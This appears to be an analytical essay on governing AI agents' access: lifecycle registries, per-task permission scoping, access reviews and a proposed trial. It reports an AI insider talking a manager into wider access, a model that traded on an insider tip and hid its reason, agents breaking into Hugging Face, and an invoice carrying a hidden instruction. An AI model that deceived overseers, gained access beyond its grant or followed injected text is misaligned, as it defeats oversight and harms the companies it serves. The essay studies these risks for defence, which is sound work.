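Some people want to manage agents much as companies manage staff. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for a registry that lists every agent's owner, business purpose, start date, access and next review. Before creating an agent, a company would have to justify it in writing, name a responsible person and specify the least access it needs. The company would update the registry whenever the agent's access or owner changed. The owner would still confirm the agent's access periodically, with help from software that analyzes its behavior. When the company retired the agent,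 it would revoke the agent's credentials.

The best argument for this is accountability. If the clerk's agent works under her login, the company can't tell from its logs whether she or the agent did something. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two staff members, says that giving agents a person's credentials has quickly become common. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

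Others would give an agent permissions for one task, or even one action, and then revoke them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), access management built around fixed policies and human logins can't handle access needs that change as an agent works. An agent should receive credentials only for the action it is about to perform, and software should authorize each tool use separately. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) objects to the employee model more directly, arguing that agents don't join, change roles or leave.

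*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that companies gave people access by role because working out what each person needed for each task was impractical, whereas an agent's task usually arrives as text that a program can read before work starts. The paper also points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons.

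The third view comes from personnel security, the field that deals with trusted people who turn against their organization. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well for AI. An AI insider might gain access by impersonating someone or carrying out a cyber attack. It might also persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming it can't do its work otherwise. Martin and Mercer therefore want organizations to test an AI system before trusting it with access and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

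These views are less opposed than they sound. *Five Primitives* objects to shared logins for the same reason NIST does, and Noyan's system keeps a fixed limit for each role. The practical disagreement is mostly about how long an agent should keep a permission and what a person should check. Martin and Mercer's warning applies either way. But they admit that many personnel security practices have little empirical evidence behind them, so applying those practices to agents wouldn't mean adopting proven methods.

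### What counts as joining, moving or leaving

Creating an agent corresponds fairly well to hiring someone, and retiring it to that person leaving. A move between jobs is harder to match. When the clerk moved from payments to reporting, her work, her manager and the systems she used all changed at about the same time, while she remained the same person. An agent's work, manager and systems can each change separately, and so can the model that does the work.

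| Event | Nearest event for an employee | What changes | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Joining | A new identity exists | Record its owner, purpose and limits |
| New task | Changing jobs | The permissions it needs | Replace the old permissions |
| New tool | Getting access to a new system | What it can reach | Ask the owner to approve the agent again |
| New model version | Someone else taking over the same login | How it behaves with the same permissions | Repeat the tests it passed before |
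| New instructions | New duties or procedures | What it tries to do | Check its purpose and test it again |
| New owner | New manager | Who is responsible | Suspend it unless the new owner accepts it |
| Retirement | Leaving | No work remains | Revoke everything and keep the records |

A new task is the closest match to an employee's job change, because the agent may no longer need its old permissions. A new tool is more like an additional grant of access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The company should then approve the agent again. It should also do so when the provider changes a tool, because that can expand what the agent can do even if no one at the company changes the agent.

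A new model version can leave every permission unchanged, so a review that looks only for changed permissions would miss it. But the company may have trusted the old version because of how it behaved in tests. Martin and Mercer warn that risks can develop if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original system did. They also describe how well-meaning developers modify an agent's instructions bit by bit, until the agent no longer behaves as it did at the start. No employee event corresponds exactly to a model upgrade, since a clerk who is promoted is still the same person.

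The comparison fails most clearly on speed. At GitLab, when an employee changes roles, a manager has a week to confirm the access the employee still has. If each new task counted as a role change, an agent that does 20 tasks a day could finish about 140 more before the manager answered, so only software could process the changes fast enough.

Another difficulty is that a company might run 50 copies of the same agent under one account. If one copy followed an attacker's instruction, the log would show the account but perhaps not which copy acted, and disabling the account would stop the other 49 too. Giving each copy its own short-lived credential would solve this, as long as the record still linked every copy to the same owner and purpose. Some agents also create subagents that last only seconds, and it would be impractical for a manager to onboard each one.

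A company records an employee's last day in its personnel system because it has to stop paying her, but an agent never resigns and can sit unused for years without anyone noticing. The company could give each agent's registration an end date and suspend the agent unless its owner renewed the registration. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes registered, active, suspended and retired agents, so that a company can cut off an agent's access without losing the record of what it did. It also lists reasons to revoke access that have no equivalent in an employee's normal departure, such as the completion of a task, a change of model or signs that someone has tampered with the agent's memory.

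Companies can erase an agent's stored notes, an advantage they don't have with employees. The clerk will still remember what she learned in payments after she loses access to it. But the company has to know where the notes are and delete them separately, because revoking the agent's permissions won't remove them.

### Whether anyone can state the need in advance

Per-task permissions require working out what a task needs before it starts. NIST regards how to do this as an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict.

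Noyan's experiment gives a partial answer. It uses 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task is labelled with the smallest set of permissions it requires, out of 15. Software applies two main filters. First, a role ceiling removes every permission the department isn't supposed to have. Then a small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, predicts from the task description which permissions the agent will need. The agent gets only the permissions that pass both filters.

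Noyan tested this on the other 100 tasks and weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 by risk. Four permissions have the highest weight, eight the middle and three the lowest, so an agent with all of them scores 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

| Access given to the agent | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% |
| Department's role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Role ceiling and task prediction | 4.85 | 84.4% |

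The 84.4% figure is measured against giving every agent every permission, which is an easy standard to beat. But task prediction also removed 78.3% of the permissions that the role ceiling alone would have allowed. This is strong evidence that a role is too broad a basis for one task's permissions, at least in this invented company.

But the score also falls when the software removes a permission that the agent needs, which happened in 23% of the tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for using the system in a company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and on average at least 90% of the grants of each permission had to be correct. None of the settings met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate of tasks losing a needed permission could be about 16% to 32%, but even the lower figure is above the 10% limit.

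At comparable settings, a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission less often than the small model (in 11% of tasks, against 21%) but granted an unneeded one more often (42%, against 23%). Noyan thinks further work on the small model would achieve little because some permissions are too broad. For example, the permission to read a database covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, and it accounted for about a third of the remaining weighted excess. Splitting it by sensitivity would let a rule or a model tell the two apart.

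Predicting permissions is probably harder in practice than in the experiment, where the invented tasks came with complete descriptions and fixed answers. A real agent may turn out to need another file halfway through a task. An attacker may also be able to alter the task's description, and the software would then predict the permissions for the attacker's version. So a company can probably list most of the permissions a routine task needs in advance, but it will need a quick way to add the rest.

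### Whether frequent removal stops useful work

At Noyan's rate, an agent doing 20 tasks a day would lack a needed permission for four or five of them. As with employees, this matters little if software can safely restore the permission at once, but it matters much more if the agent has to wait for its owner to come back and restore it.

Permissions that expire mid-task can also do damage. If an agent's permissions run out after it records a payment to a supplier but before it marks the invoice as paid, another employee or agent may pay the invoice again. A credential with a fixed lifetime may also last too long, staying valid for an hour after a five-minute task. Ending permissions when the task ends, with a time limit as a backstop, avoids most of both problems, but the software then has to detect whether a task has ended or is only waiting for an answer.

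Noyan's third filter shows how a sensible rule can stop legitimate work. The filter forbids risky combinations of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and sending web requests, because an agent with both could leak a confidential document. It had no effect while the task predictor was working, since the predictor never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then tested the filter with an attacker bypassing the predictor and the agent falling back on its department's role ceiling. In the data and analytics department, the filter blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks. All 28 needed web requests but not uploaded files. The agents lost web access because everyone in the company was allowed to read uploads.

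Across all departments, the rules blocked 57 tasks, 56 of which didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan proposes enforcing the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission of a pair, instead of removing one in advance. This should avoid nearly all the wrongful refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested it with a working agent.

Users who are interrupted too often can also bring back standing access by granting permanent approval to stop the requests. *Authorization Architectures* suggests varying the check with the risk. An agent could read low-risk data with a narrow credential, and its access would be logged. The receiving system would check riskier operations itself, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This gives up some control over low-risk access so that users don't turn off the checks altogether.

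### Whether people can judge agents' permissions at scale

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each do 20 tasks a day, and 23% of the tasks need a permission the agent lacks, which makes 4,600 requests a day. One person would need more than ten hours to answer them at eight seconds each, the students' speed in the access review experiment. If only 5% of the requests were risky enough to need a person, 230 would remain, and a few people could answer those with time to think about each one.

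Reviewing standing permissions would be no easier. If each of the 1,000 agents had accumulated 60 permissions, owners would have to make 60,000 decisions, which would take about 133 hours at the same speed. Managers at the large European company revoked only 1.2% of rights when reviewing people whose jobs they presumably understood. An agent's owner may know less about what the agent did on a given day than a manager knows about the clerk's work.

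The wording of permissions makes this worse. *Five Primitives* points out that the important question is often whether an agent may email a particular person or move a particular amount, and permission to use the email or payment system doesn't answer it. An owner who sees "may send email" in a review will probably approve it, because the agent does send email.

Asking a person for approval each time isn't a reliable alternative. NIST compares it with an attack in which criminals send so many login prompts to someone's phone that the person eventually approves one. An agent that keeps asking for access can train its user to click "allow". NIST mentions the suggestion of an approved "flight plan", where the user agrees to a set of actions before the agent starts. The user then makes fewer decisions, but has to spot an unnecessary action in a plan that otherwise looks reasonable.

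No published study seems to have measured how accurately owners judge agents' permissions in periodic reviews. The case against such reviews rests on arithmetic and on reviews of people's access, but agents could be easier to review in some ways. A company can rerun an agent's task without a permission to see whether the task fails, and Martin and Mercer note that automated tests can be run on language models endlessly. An owner who saw the result might decide much better than a manager who has only a job title and a list of obscure permission names.

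### Access that nobody granted

An access review covers only the permissions on its list. An unregistered agent, which *Authorization Architectures* calls a "shadow agent", may not be on that list. If it uses a shared key or an employee's login, the review shows only the key or the employee. The sabotage study describes much the same weakness, in that a departing technician had created accounts under false names, but an employee may set up a shadow agent with no bad intentions.

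An agent can also gain access that nobody granted it. NIST says that companies often store keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that even a tightly restricted agent might exploit a vulnerability or find credentials that nobody manages any more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Reviewing granted permissions doesn't reveal access gained through a break-in, and having permissions expire after each task doesn't remove it.

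If an agent persuades its owner to expand its access, the new permission appears in the access review with a valid approval and a plausible reason. The reviewer may be the same owner who believed that reason. Someone else would have to check whether the agent could have done its work without the permission.

Agents can also cause harm using only the access they are supposed to have. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a language model traded on a tip about a company's shares, despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the reason from its manager. They caution that this can be explained without assuming that the model intended to deceive as a person would. An access review would have confirmed that the model was allowed to trade, as it would have for Kerviel. *Authorization Architectures* describes a less obvious problem, in which an agent combines a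 person's calendar, location, email and contacts and infers something that none of them discloses alone. Each permission would look reasonable in a review even if the combination was not.

Personnel security's main warning is correct, whether or not an agent has anything like a motive. A company has to look for unusual behavior, close forgotten accounts and find exposed keys, as well as review the permissions it granted. These measures work better when agents start with few permissions, because unexpected actions then stand out more. But Martin and Mercer's specific proposals, such as having models from different suppliers check each other's output, are based on an analogy with human colleagues, and their paper doesn't test them.

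### What standards and products offer so far

NIST hasn't yet told companies how to manage agents' access. Its February 2026 concept paper consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or last only for a task. This is close to the disagreement over whether to manage agents through a lifecycle, like staff, or grant them access per task. The proposed project would cover agents inside companies, which are easier to control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

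The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November 2026. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"), the center is still asking for feedback to help decide whether a demonstration would be the best result. The talk announcement describes the demonstration as planned.

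NIST does name existing standards that companies could build on, and each covers only part of the problem:

| Standard | What it could do for agents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Prove which program is making a request | Whether that program should get what it asks for |
| OAuth 2.0 | Let an agent act for a user without the user's password | How to fit broad permissions to a particular task |
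| SCIM | Create, update and remove agents' identities across systems | Who decides, and when |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe a permission in detail, down to a single transaction | How to turn a request in plain language into those details |

The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes what companies can already use to secure agents and which identity and authorization problems remain. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the paper recommends adopting proven standards such as OAuth 2.0 and treating agents as full participants in access management, with clear governance and lifecycle controls. The foundation develops identity standards, so it has some interest in companies extending them instead of starting again. The advice could still be right, since existing systems already support the standards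 and NIST gives similar advice.

NIST says many vendors are building registries, credentials and governance tools for agents. Companies that sell identity software, such as Microsoft (Entra) and Okta, stand to gain if every agent needs a managed account. Recording each agent's owner and scheduling reviews would help a company find agents that nobody is responsible for, but wouldn't show that the owner had judged the permissions correctly.

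### Expiring permissions and reviews of the rules

A combined design would let software handle each task's permissions and ask people about the things that change more slowly. At the clerk's company, an agent for the finance team might work like this:

1. The finance director registers the agent, becomes its owner and states its purpose, which is to prepare spending reports. The registration lasts six months unless she renews it.
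2. She approves a ceiling for that purpose. It includes viewing suppliers and invoices and running reports, but not changing bank details or approving payments.
3. When someone requests a report, software grants the agent the permissions for that report and removes them when it is finished.
4. If the agent needs something else within the ceiling, software can grant it for the same task. Anything outside the ceiling goes to a person, and that permission also ends with the task.
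5. A new tool, model version or set of instructions suspends the agent until it has passed its tests again. If the director leaves the company, the agent stops unless someone else takes responsibility for it.
6. Every quarter, the director and the system owners review the agent's purpose, its ceiling, the automatic approvals and the exceptions people granted.

This would have prevented the agent in the clerk's example from receiving all nine of her rights. If an invoice contained an instruction to change a supplier's bank details, the agent would not have permission to make the change, and the request would go to a person who could ask why a spending report required it.

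The reviews would also be much smaller. Suppose the company's 1,000 agents serve 20 purposes, with 15 permissions in the ceiling for each. People would review 300 permissions instead of 60,000, and software could check the personnel records to see whether the owners still worked there. But one wrong decision would affect 50 agents on average.

Privilege creep could then move into the ceiling, as it can into the list of permissions that employees may request. After repeated requests for the same exception, someone will probably add the permission to the ceiling to save time. An outdated permission would do less harm there than in an account, because an agent could use it only when a task called for it. Giving each addition to the ceiling an end date would also help.

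If the task predictor fails, the ceiling also protects less than it might seem to. In Noyan's test, it left an average score of 22.35 out of 31, and it improved the working predictor's result by only 0.2 percentage points. That improvement came from two permissions that the tasks actually needed. A ceiling for a narrow purpose, like the spending reports, should do better than one for an entire department, but Noyan didn't test this.

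The design also puts a lot of trust in the software that issues permissions. An attacker who took it over could give any agent any permission the software can issue, and an administrator's mistake would affect every task at once. Companies would have to restrict and monitor that software more closely than the agents, and keep it separate from them.

Combining expiry with access reviews still looks better than using either alone. Expiry removes leftover permissions faster than any reviewer could, and reviews can catch an agent whose purpose has ended or a rule that has become too generous. Neither deals with break-ins, so companies would also need monitoring. However, this judgment draws on separate results from simulations, reviews of employees' access, and interviews, because nobody has published a comparison of these designs in a working company.

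### A trial that could compare the designs

A company, or preferably several, could run such a comparison with four groups of agents:

| | No periodic review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions stay until someone removes them** | Standing access | The employee model |
| **Permissions end with each task** | Expiry alone | The combined design |

The company should assign whole teams to groups at random, because one team's agents may share an owner, an account or a set of rules. The agents with standing access and no reviews should do only low-risk work. The trial would have to last at least a year to include four quarterly reviews, some changes of owner and model, and tasks that come up only at year-end.

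The researchers could measure leftover access with CreepScope's measure of permissions that remain after their last use, weighted by the harm they could do. They should also record how many tasks fail or wait for a permission, how long people spend on approvals and reviews, and how often users choose a permanent approval to avoid being asked again. Specialists who don't know which group an agent is in should judge a sample of the permissions, because otherwise the trial would measure only whether each design follows its own rules.

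Comparing the combined design with expiry alone would show whether reviews still find anything worth the effort. Comparing it with the employee model would show whether reducing leftover access justifies the interrupted tasks. If the tasks were independent, about 130 per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 23% rate of missing permissions from the 10% that Noyan considers acceptable. But tasks done by the same agent resemble each other, so the trial would need more tasks, spread over many agents.

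Serious incidents are too rare to compare in this way. If 25 agents worked for a year, or 300 agent-months, without a break-in, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 agent-months (3 / 300). The researchers would have to create test cases, such as a harmless decoy key in a configuration file, an invoice with a hidden instruction, or an agent whose owner has supposedly left. They could count how often an agent used the key or followed the instruction, and how long it took anyone to notice.
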